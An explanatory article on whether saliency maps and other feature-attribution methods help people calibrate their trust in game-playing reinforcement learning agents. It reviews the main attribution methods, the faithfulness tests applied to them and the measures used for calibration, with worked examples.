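# Do feature-attribution explanations calibrate human trust in AI agents?

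## Agents, saliency maps and calibrated trust

A saliency map is an image that highlights the parts of an input that most influenced a program's decision. A *feature attribution* method scores each part of the input by how much it influenced the output, and the map displays these scores. Researchers have made such maps for programs that label photographs and for programs that play video games, where the map is a coloured layer over the game screen. The game-playing programs are mostly reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time.

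Some researchers also hope that saliency maps will calibrate trust, so that a person who can see what an agent relied on will trust a good agent and be wary of a bad one. Most experiments testing this date from 2018 to 2023 and used small agents playing simple games. The maps are still in use, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes their role in work on such agents as mainly exploratory.

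### An agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man

Several of the experiments used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player steers a yellow figure through a maze, eating dots for points and avoiding ghosts. A few "power pills" briefly turn the ghosts blue, and the figure can then eat the ghosts for a bonus. For *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained several agents on this game. The agents received the raw pixels of the screen and chose among nine joystick actions.

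The standard vocabulary comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The *state* is the situation the agent faces at a given moment, here the current screen. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, usually a neural network in modern agents. After each action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The agent's only objective, according to the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, is to maximize its total reward over the long run.

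That total needs a name too. In a game that ends after n more steps, the *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

The *Q-value* of an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the return it will get if it takes a now and follows its policy afterwards. (Many agents give later rewards slightly less weight, so a point now counts for slightly more than a point in a minute.) A later chapter of the same book, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describes these values as a way to credit a single action for its long-term consequences.

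Suppose the agent earns 1 point per dot and stands at a junction. The left corridor holds three dots and leads to a ghost that will end the game. The right corridor is empty but leads to a part of the maze with forty dots. Going left brings the next reward sooner, but its Q-value should be about 3, while the Q-value of going right could be close to 40. An agent with accurate estimates turns right, but one with poor estimates may turn left, and an observer could not detect the error from the size of the estimates.

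One common design, the deep Q-network, outputs a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. Other agents output a probability for each action and one estimate of how good the current state is. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) studied agents of this second kind and drew separate saliency maps for the choice of action and the estimate of the state's value.

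### What the map shows and what it leaves out

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a saliency map as the agent's state overlaid with a heat map of the pixels that mattered most for its decision. At the junction, a map might colour the ghost on the left brightly, the yellow figure less brightly and the rest of the maze hardly at all. One way to make a saliency map is to blur a small patch of the screen, measure how much the network's output changes, and repeat this across the whole image.

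A bright ghost therefore means that the output depended on the pixels around the ghost. It is tempting to read much more into it.

The map may not show which action the ghost favoured. Greydanus and colleagues square the change in the output, so a patch that pushed the agent towards the left corridor and a patch that pushed it away can look equally bright. Not all maps have this limitation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Huber and colleagues adapted, in principle gives positive scores to evidence for a decision and negative scores to evidence against it.

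A saliency map also doesn't explain why the highlighted pixels affect an agent's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent playing Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. Enemies near the player seemed to be brighter on the map, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot close enemies and avoid them. The researchers recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's brightness with its distance from the player. For the five enemies, the correlations ranged from about −0.30 to 0.12, weak and inconsistent in sign. When the researchers altered the game to move the enemies closer and farther away, every correlation fell within 0.07 of zero. The agent's output did depend on the enemies' pixels, but the obvious explanation for this was wrong. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses, which an experimenter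 must then test by other means.

Finally, a saliency map is a *local explanation*, which covers one decision in one state. Someone who has seen the map at the junction still does not know what the agent will do after it eats a power pill. For that they need a *global explanation*, which covers the agent's behaviour across many states. A common form is the *strategy summary*, a short video of selected moments from the agent's play. Huber and colleagues combined strategy summaries with saliency maps because the summary shows what the agent does in many situations and the maps show which information it used in each of them.

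### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of this research borrows its account of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors* that predates the agents studied here. Lee and See were concerned with autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers. They define trust as an attitude of expecting an agent to help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Their term "agent" covers people as well as machines.

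*Reliance* is behaviour, such as handing the Ms. Pac-Man agent the joystick or leaving it alone when a ghost comes near. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance because other factors also affect whether people rely on a system. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and an operator who is very confident in their own skill will tend towards manual control. *Trustworthiness* is the system's actual competence and reliability, which do not depend on how anyone feels about it.

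Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, trace the idea to Muir (1987). In Muir's account, a supervisor has to learn to match their trust to the machine's trustworthiness and use the machine accordingly. Lee and See plot trust against capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. *Overtrust* lies above the line, where trust exceeds capability, and *undertrust*, which they call distrust, lies below it.

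Two refinements of calibrated trust, resolution and specificity, matter for game-playing agents. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. It is poor if a person trusts a superb agent and a hopeless one almost equally, even if the average is about right. *Specificity* is how well trust distinguishes between an agent's particular abilities. If an agent clears dots well but handles ghosts badly, a person whose trust is specific will leave it alone in an empty corridor and take over when a ghost appears.

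Both too much and too little trust in automation have caused harm. Lee and See cite pilots who trusted an autopilot and failed to intervene as it crashed their Airbus A320. They also cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. Cancro and colleagues describe operators who trusted a Patriot missile system's targeting and shot down a Royal Air Force jet. As an example of too little trust, Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

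An explanation can therefore raise trust without improving its calibration. For example, a person might rate two Ms. Pac-Man agents, one strong and one weak, at 4 on a 7-point scale, then rate both at 6 after seeing some attractive saliency maps. Average trust has gone up by half, but the person now overrates the weak agent more than before and is no better at telling the two apart. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) observe that much of the work on explainable AI examines whether explanations increase trust, and object that higher trust is not desirable in itself.

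### How a map could calibrate trust

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust in a machine: how well it performs, by what process it works, and for what purpose its designers made it. They also note that people infer one from another, and may estimate a machine's performance from an understanding of its process. A saliency map is information about process. The hope that it will calibrate trust is a hope about exactly this inference, which has three steps:

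1. The map reveals which parts of the screen the agent used.
2. The person compares them with the parts that matter in the game.
3. Trust rises where the two agree and falls where they do not.

Greydanus and colleagues report a case in which saliency maps seem to have worked well. Several of their half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents played badly. In the maps, these agents appeared to be tracking the corridors, whose appearance changes as the dots disappear, and ignoring the ghosts. Anyone who knows the game can see that this is a poor way to play. The researchers then checked the rewards and found that the agent received zero reward when a ghost caught it, so it was not directly penalised for being caught. They argue that maps can also expose an agent that earns high rewards for the wrong reasons. This use is more valuable because the problem would not be visible in the agent's score.

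But these researchers had built the agents and already knew that they played badly. For an ordinary observer without that knowledge, each step depends on a condition that may not hold.

The first step needs a *faithful* map, one that reflects what drove the decision. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the map looks. A method that coloured the ghosts for every agent, good or bad, would produce very plausible pictures of Ms. Pac-Man but would not help anyone tell the agents apart. People might trust it anyway. Lee and See review studies of aids that point out targets, in which people trusted and followed the aid more when its images were more realistic. They also describe a study in which pilots were more willing to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures.

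The second step requires the supervisor to read the map correctly. According to Cancro and colleagues, information about influence is supposed to let the supervisor compare the weights of the inputs with their own mental model of what is important in the task. That comparison goes wrong if the supervisor misjudges what the coloured region represents, as with the Amidar enemies. Specialists can make this mistake too. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 equated the bright regions with the agent's focus, and 40 also included a proposed explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

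The third step needs a link from the reading to competence, perhaps the condition most easily overlooked. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, argue that a map is useful only if the person and the network agree on which features matter for a given outcome. A good agent may use different features from a good human player. Greydanus and colleagues trained an agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, that beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time. Their maps showed that as the ball approached, the agent used almost nothing on the screen except its own paddle. A person who believes that good players watch the ball would rate this agent poorly, and would be wrong about how well it plays against that opponent. Greydanus and colleagues took the same map as a sign that the agent had memorised a winning routine against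 a predictable opponent and would not be robust elsewhere. It is reasonable to judge the agent competent against that opponent and unreliable elsewhere, so how much a person should trust it depends on where it will play, which the map does not show.

### Why an agent is harder to judge than an image classifier

For a program that labels photographs, a saliency map is fairly directly linked to competence. If the program answers "robin" and the map highlights the bird, a person can check the answer against the photograph and see from the map that the answer is based on the right part of the image. The program learned from examples with correct answers, and a new photograph has a correct answer too.

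An agent at a junction in Ms. Pac-Man is not told the correct action. Sutton and Barto use this to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning: the agent has to discover by trial which actions earn reward. An observer can't easily judge the action either, because a left turn that looks foolish may start a good route, and one that looks sensible may lose a life fifty moves later. Towers and colleagues add that training aims to maximise total reward over a whole game, not to choose the best-looking next action. A person who learns from a saliency map that "the ghost mattered here" therefore still has to infer how the agent's use of information about ghosts will affect hundreds of later moves. Huber and colleagues suggest this extra inference as a possible reason why people found maps harder to use for agents than for image classifiers. One of their participants wrote, "I don't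 know if I would prefer an AI that 'looked' around more".

The score of a complete game measures competence at scoring points, and experimenters use it to establish which agent is better. But an agent pursues whatever its reward defines, which may not be a high score. One of the agents that Towers and colleagues trained lost half a point for every time step it stayed alive, so it learned to die quickly. It may play very well by its own reward, but it is a poor choice for anyone who wants a high score. Ghosts matter to the decisions of both this agent and one that is trying to survive, and a saliency map could colour them brightly for both.

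## How saliency maps are computed and checked

Two methods can colour the same Ms. Pac-Man screen quite differently for the same agent and decision. Which map is faithful depends on what each method measures. Participants in the human studies saw maps made by blurring, SARFA and layer-wise relevance propagation, three of the methods described below. Shapley values have a stronger theoretical basis but are much harder to compute.

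### Blurring a patch and rerunning the agent

Greydanus and colleagues treat the network as a black box. They blur each patch of the current frame, leave the earlier frames sharp and rerun the agent. They use a blur because it mostly removes information, whereas a grey square, though simpler, would add edges and colour that the network may react to. If the patch contains the ball in Pong, the agent gets a smear in roughly the right place and becomes less certain where the ball is.

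The agent's last layer produces one number per action, the *logit*. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Write π(I) for the list of logits on the original frame and π(I′) for the list on the blurred frame. The score of the patch is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

The score at each sampled pixel is half the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of logits. The researchers calculate it at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 reruns for one 80 × 80 frame, and then stretch the result to full size. For the map of the state's value, they use the value estimate instead of the logits. They preferred logits to probabilities for a visual reason, that the maps came out sharper, but the choice also affects what the maps highlight.

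### Scoring only the chosen action

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) uses a chess position to show two errors in saliency maps. The chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps Black's rook and queen. White's own queen has no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move by about the same amount, so the score above marks it as important. Removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without changing the value of the chosen move, yet the pawn is also marked as important.

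Their alternative is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. It starts from the chosen action's share of the softmax, and measures how far this share falls when a feature changes. If â is the chosen action, s the original state and s′ the perturbed one, then

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

SARFA then discounts features that reshuffle the other actions among themselves. It takes a softmax over the other actions only, before and after the perturbation, and compares the two with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The final score is the harmonic mean of Δp and a similarity term K, so it is low if either of them is low:

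K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent's outputs for three actions are 3, 1 and 0, so it takes the first action. Perturbing feature A lowers all three outputs by 2, perturbing feature B lowers only the first, and perturbing feature C raises only the third.

| Feature | Outputs after perturbation | Greydanus score | Fall in the chosen output | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, −2) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
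| B | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.59 |
| C | (3, 1, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0.28 |

The Greydanus score is ½(2² + 2² + 2²) = 6 for A and ½ × 2² = 2 for B, so A ranks well above B. But perturbing A leaves the action probabilities unchanged at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, because subtracting the same number from every output cancels out in the softmax. Perturbing B cuts the chosen action's probability from 0.8438 to 0.4223 and doesn't change the relative probabilities of the other two, so Δp = 0.4215, K = 1, and S = 2 × 0.4215 / 1.4215 ≈ 0.59. The simpler score in the fourth column, which some older methods use, is the same for A and B.

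C resembles the black pawn, so by Puri and colleagues' reasoning it should score low. But it scores 0.28, barely less than the 0.30 it would get without the discount. The scores also depend on the units of the reward. If the game awarded ten times as many points and every output grew tenfold, C's score would drop to almost nothing and B's would rise to 0.67.

If the outputs are Q-values, the Greydanus score correctly shows that A affects the agent's estimate of how good the state is, because A adds two points to the value of every action. But a viewer would be wrong to take the bright patch as the reason for a left turn.

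SARFA's maps helped chess players solve puzzles, and agreed better than the older maps with the pieces that three experts had marked on 100 puzzle positions. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that agreement with experts measures whether a map matches human reasoning (its plausibility). An agent can win with reasoning that no expert would recognise, and a faithful map of that agent would agree poorly with the experts.

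### Passing relevance backwards

Huber and colleagues' 2021 study of Ms. Pac-Man agents used layer-wise relevance propagation, which requires access to the network's weights but no reruns. The method starts with the Q-value of the chosen action and works backward layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share of that value among the neuron's inputs. The shares in every layer add up to the original Q-value, so the pixel scores do too.

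The designer has to choose a rule for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −1, the common z⁺ rule divides the 10 among the positive contributions in proportion to their size, so the inputs receive 7.5, 2.5 and 0. The argmax rule, which Huber and colleagues introduced in earlier work, assigns all 10 to the largest contributor. They use the argmax rule between the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, and the z⁺ rule elsewhere.

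Relevance propagation can produce negative scores, but these rules drop them, so a ghost that counted against the chosen turn would get no colour for that.

The argmax rule was meant to make the maps more selective. With the z⁺ rule alone, the map of a Ms. Pac-Man screen covered nearly every object, while the argmax map concentrated on the player's surroundings. The narrower map is easier to read, but a separate test is needed to determine whether it is also more faithful. Relevance propagation is still in use, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* relies on it for its main results.

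### Shapley values

The Greydanus score and SARFA disturb one feature at a time, so they can mislead when features work together or can replace each other. Shapley values, which come from game theory, address this by covering every combination of known and unknown features.

Suppose that an agent at a junction turns right with probability 0.2 if it knows nothing about the screen, 0.6 if it knows only where the ghost is, 0.3 if it knows only where the power pill is, and 0.9 if it knows both. Learning about the ghost first adds 0.4, and learning about it after the pill adds 0.6. The ghost's Shapley value is the average, 0.5. For the pill, the two increases are 0.1 and 0.3, and the average is 0.2. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.7. With n features the same calculation reads

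φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over every subset C of the features that leaves out i, and v(C) is the agent's expected output when it knows only the features in C. To find v(C), one averages over states that the agent visits and that match the known features. The calculation therefore never needs a smeared or half-covered screen that the game could not produce.

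In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey (2023) worked out how to apply Shapley values to agents and judged earlier attempts incorrect or incomplete. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) uses one framework to explain three things: *behaviour*, the probability of an action; *prediction*, the estimated return; and *outcome*, the return the agent would actually get if it had to act on partial information in this one state and then continued as usual. Outcome seems closest to what a person needs to judge competence, because a feature may change what an agent does without changing how well it performs.

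Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute because the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Thirty-six features already give about 69 billion subsets, and a game screen has thousands of pixels. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train networks to predict the values instead. They could compute the exact values for a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with eight features and 53 states, and there the mean squared error of their approximation fell below 0.01. The error was larger when one approximation fed into the next. Their largest version had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training levelled off after roughly the same number of updates as in their other large versions, but nobody can compute the exact values at that size, and the researchers say that the training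 loss does not measure accuracy. They leave tests with human users to future work.

A low average error may also hide a poor ranking, and viewers see the ranking. Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, compared approximate Shapley values with exact ones, computed by enumerating every subset, in tic-tac-toe and in Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board. They first tried the common approach, in which a separate network learns to predict the agent's values from partly hidden boards. For the expected return, the rank correlation with the exact Shapley values was 0.63 in tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, 0.49 against a stronger one and 0.66 in Minesweeper. They object that such explanations describe the separate network and not the agent. Their own design uses one network both to act and to explain, and reached 0.67, 0.67 and 0.80. Even on boards this small, the best method still misorders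 a fair number of squares.

Computing Shapley values for a game like Ms. Pac-Man requires shrinking the screen first. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a network to condense the frames into 16 numbers and computes Shapley values for those. This makes the computation manageable, but each score now applies to a learned number instead of a ghost or a corridor, so a viewer would first have to find out what the number represents. One of the paper's agents took the same action in every recorded state, and its attributions were close to zero, which is correct because nothing on the screen affected its action.

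### Randomising the network's layers

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of whether a saliency map depends on what an image classifier has learned. The tester replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers and draws the map again, then randomises the next layer as well, and continues down to the input. At each stage the tester measures how similar the new map is to the original. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned in the randomised layers, and the method that produced it fails the test. Passing doesn't show that a method is good, because a map that changes may still be wrong.

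Huber and colleagues checked how much their argmax maps depend on the network's learned weights, using 1,000 steps of Ms. Pac-Man. The maps did depend on the weights, but too little on those in the last two layers, which are fully connected and convert the visual patterns from the earlier layers into one value per action. They concluded that the maps are "not class discriminatory". For an agent, this means that the map hardly depends on which action one asks about. A participant who looks at such a map to find out why the agent went right may learn which objects the network responded to, but little about why it chose right over left.

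In the 2022 benchmark, Huber and colleagues ran the same test on five perturbation methods: the Greydanus score, SARFA, occlusion, RISE and LIME. Occlusion covers a patch with a flat colour and records the fall in the chosen action's Q-value. RISE covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results. LIME fits a simple model to the effects of deleting whole segments. The team trained deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite and used 1,000 states from each game.

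The Greydanus maps barely changed when the researchers randomized the output layer, although that layer affects the decision most directly. To find out why, they built two variants of the method. Covering the patch with black instead of blurring it made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend far more on the learned weights. The problem therefore comes from adding up the changes over all actions, as with feature A in the example. If altering a patch ​strongly changes the layer below the output, it will probably also change that total substantially, whatever the final weights are.

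LIME also had a suspicious result on one of the three similarity measures, but this was probably due to the measure rather than LIME. The measure is sensitive to edges, and LIME's maps for a given state always share the same segment boundaries.

### Removing and restoring pixels

In a *deletion* test, the tester removes pixels from the input, starting with those that score highest on the map. If the map is faithful, the agent's output should fall quickly. In an *insertion* test, the tester starts from a fully covered screen and restores the highest-scored pixels first, and a faithful map should make the output rise quickly.

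Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they thought deletion was too similar to how perturbation methods create their maps. They covered the screen with either black, which resembles the background of most Atari games, or random pixel values. They then restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, and used the area under the resulting curve as the score.

They measured saliency for the value of the state by tracking the Q-value of the chosen action. For the choice of action, they tracked that action's *advantage*, which is its Q-value minus the average Q-value over all actions. In the three-action example, the advantage of the chosen action starts at 3 − 4/3 ≈ 1.67. Perturbing A leaves it unchanged, while perturbing B reduces it to 0.33.

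These are the average scores for Ms. Pac-Man, where higher is better:

| Map | State value, black cover | Action choice, black cover | State value, random cover | Action choice, random cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | −0.13 | 2.98 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
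| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

The bottom row gives the baseline, a random map. The Greydanus map is only slightly better than a random map in three of the four columns and worse in the other. Occlusion does best on the value of the state and SARFA on the choice of action, but only when the colour used to make the map suits the colour used to cover the screen in the test. Black occlusion beats every other map in the first column but does worse than a random map in the third. Scores also varied a lot between states. For example, the score of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2.

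Results in the other games were also mixed. LIME scored best on most measures in Breakout. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat the main configuration of every method on the choice of action under random cover, but changing the colour or blur of the perturbation put occlusion and SARFA back ahead.

Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods can identify the most relevant region in general. Each is suited to a narrower question, such as which objects mattered to the choice of action. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, most of the methods often highlighted the displayed score, but SARFA did not do so in any map the researchers examined. The score is a good clue to how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to decide which way to turn. A viewer who sees the score highlighted and concludes that the agent uses it to choose moves has probably mistaken evidence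 about how the agent values its situation for evidence about how it acts.

The researchers tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them by insertion score and running time. They warn against the usual practice of adjusting the settings by hand until the maps look reasonable, because those maps may not show what influences the agent's actions.

Conflicts between such tests may be unavoidable. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the highlighted features alone are enough to preserve the output, and another checks whether removing them lowers it. Suppose an agent turns right whenever it sees a ghost on the left, and two ghosts are there. A map that highlights only one of them passes the first test,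 because that ghost alone would make the agent turn right. It fails the second, because the agent would still turn right if only the other ghost were there. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which test to use, and that the choice has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their case study is about notices to people whom a bank has refused credit, but the argument also applies to maps meant to calibrate trust. Before testing such a map, one has to decide what viewers will take it to mean.

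All of these tests stop at the agent's next output. A mistake also changes what the agent sees afterwards, and the agent may recover or make further mistakes. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, measure how inputs affect the whole task for robot controllers that use camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They replace one kind of input during one phase of a task, for example by substituting an average image for the camera's view, and let the robot continue to the end. Each input's score is its Shapley contribution to finishing the task. Across 30 simulated tasks, this method identified critical inputs more faithfully than one based on the immediate change in action. In 25 of the tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases. The method scores whole inputs rather than regions of an image, so it doesn't produce a saliency map, but the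 results suggest that a saliency map for the next action can miss much of what determines whether the agent completes the task.

### Moving objects in the game

A smeared ball or a half-covered maze never occurs in normal play, so we can't tell whether the network's response to one reflects its ordinary behaviour. Atrey and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the game itself. They used versions of Breakout and Amidar in which an experimenter can move objects or change the score, and the game then draws a normal screen.

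They first restate a claim about a saliency map so that an experiment could show it to be false. The restated claim must name the objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow. Few of the 46 published claims they surveyed had been tested experimentally, and some were almost impossible to falsify, such as the statement that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

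In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often drill a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel lights up on the saliency map, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should also light up. Researchers tested this by sliding the whole wall sideways. The tunnel became fainter when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern still did not return. Because the brightness depended heavily on the tunnel's position, the map does not support the general claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels.

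The Amidar experiment exposed a different weakness. The saliency maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's figure, which could mean that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples and followed the first 1,000 steps of play. The agent received less reward under every change, by differing amounts and usually because it died early, so the display did affect its play. But the brightness of the score stayed close to the original pattern. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one was statistically significant. A person watching the maps would therefore have had no warning that the agent was playing worse.

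The other two kinds of map that they tested, one based on blurring and one on gradients, showed similar trends. (A gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.)

Huber and colleagues note that a false hypothesis in these experiments may come from a faulty map or from a person misreading a good one, and the experiments don't show which. The difference matters less for the question of trust than for improving the maps, because a viewer relies on the map and their reading of it together.

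### Testing maps against a known answer

The cleanest test of a saliency map would use an agent whose real reasons are already known. Greydanus and colleagues came close when they added pixels to the screen revealing an expert agent's most likely move, and trained agents that could exploit the hint. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, observe that this is the only case in that study where the researchers verified a map, and that they had planted the answer themselves.

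Maier and colleagues rebuilt the Atari 2600 console in software to create a test object that is complex but completely understood. Every step from the joystick to the screen can be inspected, and gradient methods can run on the console. Their two versions exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a reference emulator in all 64 supported games. An experimenter can use an attribution method to identify which byte of memory produced a given pixel, then check the result against the correct answer. So far the researchers have traced only the path from the joystick to the screen, as a demonstration. The console does not include the agent's network, so it does not make the agent's reasons any easier to look up.

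## How experiments measure calibration

Calibration relates a person's trust to an agent's competence, so an experiment has to measure both. The most direct method is to ask people how often the agent will succeed and compare their answers with its record. For instance, people might estimate the percentage of mazes in which the agent will clear every dot without losing a life.

### Calibration error and discrimination

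The *calibration error* is the average gap between the success rate that people state and the actual success rate, with every gap counted as positive. *Discrimination* is the difference between people's estimates for a more and a less competent agent. If t is a person's estimate, c is the agent's actual rate and there are n agents, then

Calibration error = (|t₁ − c₁| + … + |tₙ − cₙ|) / n

Discrimination = t(strong) − t(weak)

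Suppose one agent succeeds in 90% of its games and another in 50%. People estimate both rates, see some explanations, and estimate again.

| | Actual | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Weak agent | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Calibration error | | 15 points | 17.5 points |
| Discrimination | 40 points | 10 points | 5 points |

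Average trust rises by 17.5 points. The error for the strong agent falls from 20 points to 5, so a researcher who tested only that agent would report a success. But the error for the weak agent grows from 10 points to 30, which raises the calibration error across both agents from 15 points to 17.5. Discrimination, already far below the true gap, halves. Someone who couldn't tell the agents apart and gave both the same figure, anywhere between 50% and 90%, would have a calibration error of 20 points, only a little worse than the people in the example, both before and after.

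Both measures are worth reporting. If two agents have true success rates of 90% and 50%, estimates of 50% and 10% separate them by the right amount but are each 40 points too low. A person who raises both estimates from 40% to 70% cuts their average calibration error from 30 points to 20 without learning which agent is better. When people start out too distrustful, any explanation that raises their trust in every agent will seem to improve calibration.

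Researchers also have to calculate each participant's gap before averaging. If half the participants put the strong agent at 80% and half at 100%, the average estimate is exactly right even though every participant is off by 10 points.

### Trust ratings

Many experiments ask people how much they agree with a statement such as "I trust this agent", on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. Calibration error can't be calculated from these ratings, because a 4 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular success rate, and converting it to 80% would be arbitrary. Researchers can still measure discrimination by subtracting a weak agent's rating from a strong agent's, but they can't tell whether the difference is the right size, because the true gap between the agents isn't measured in scale points.

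Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 studies and found this kind of comparison to be the most common measure of calibration. They object that it is relative, because people may rightly trust the better system more and still overrate both. Some of the studies instead correlate trust with reliability, which is closer to the definition of calibration, but a person whose trust changes sharply whenever reliability changes may be overreacting.

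The review left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. Wischnewski and colleagues argue that nobody can judge whether a rise in trust is appropriate without knowing how good the system is.

They also noticed that many trust questionnaires cover performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See distinguish, but that few researchers analyse them separately. Saliency maps give information about process, so a participant who feels better informed about how an agent works could give it a higher total score without expecting it to win any more games.

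### Choosing, delegating and taking advice

Experimenters can also observe what people do, for example by having them choose which of two agents should play on their behalf. If the experimenter knows the agents' scores, each choice can be marked right or wrong, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. But a choice shows only which agent a person ranks higher, not by how much. In the example above, people would pick the strong agent both before and after the explanation, so the test would not detect the fall in discrimination.

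Delegation gives a finer measure if the experimenter can work out how much a person should delegate. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images. They could check each image themselves or pass it to an automated aid, and they earned credit for speed and accuracy. Because the researchers had set the aid's reliability, they could calculate how many images participants should ideally delegate, and they counted 18 delegated images as overtrust and 10 as undertrust. The drawback is that people may delegate just to save work.

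With a game-playing agent, experimenters can measure calibration by letting people take over the joystick. Whether a takeover was right depends on how the game would have gone without it. In a simulator, experimenters can check this by restoring the game to the moment of the takeover and letting the agent play on.

Cancro and colleagues point out that knowing an agent is 99% accurate doesn't help a supervisor recognise the one case in a hundred where it is wrong. Research on AI advice therefore looks at reliance case by case. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments of this kind in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Some report the *agreement fraction*, the share of decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's, or the *switch fraction*, the share in which the person changes their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the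 advice was correct.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose left or right at 20 junctions, then see an agent's advice and choose again. The agent is right at 15 junctions. Ana and Ben make the same first choices, 13 of them correct. They disagree with the agent at eight junctions, and the agent is right at five of these and wrong at three.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to correct advice | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
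| Switches to wrong advice | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Agreement with the agent | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Total switches | 5 | 5 |
| Correct final answers | 16 | 12 |

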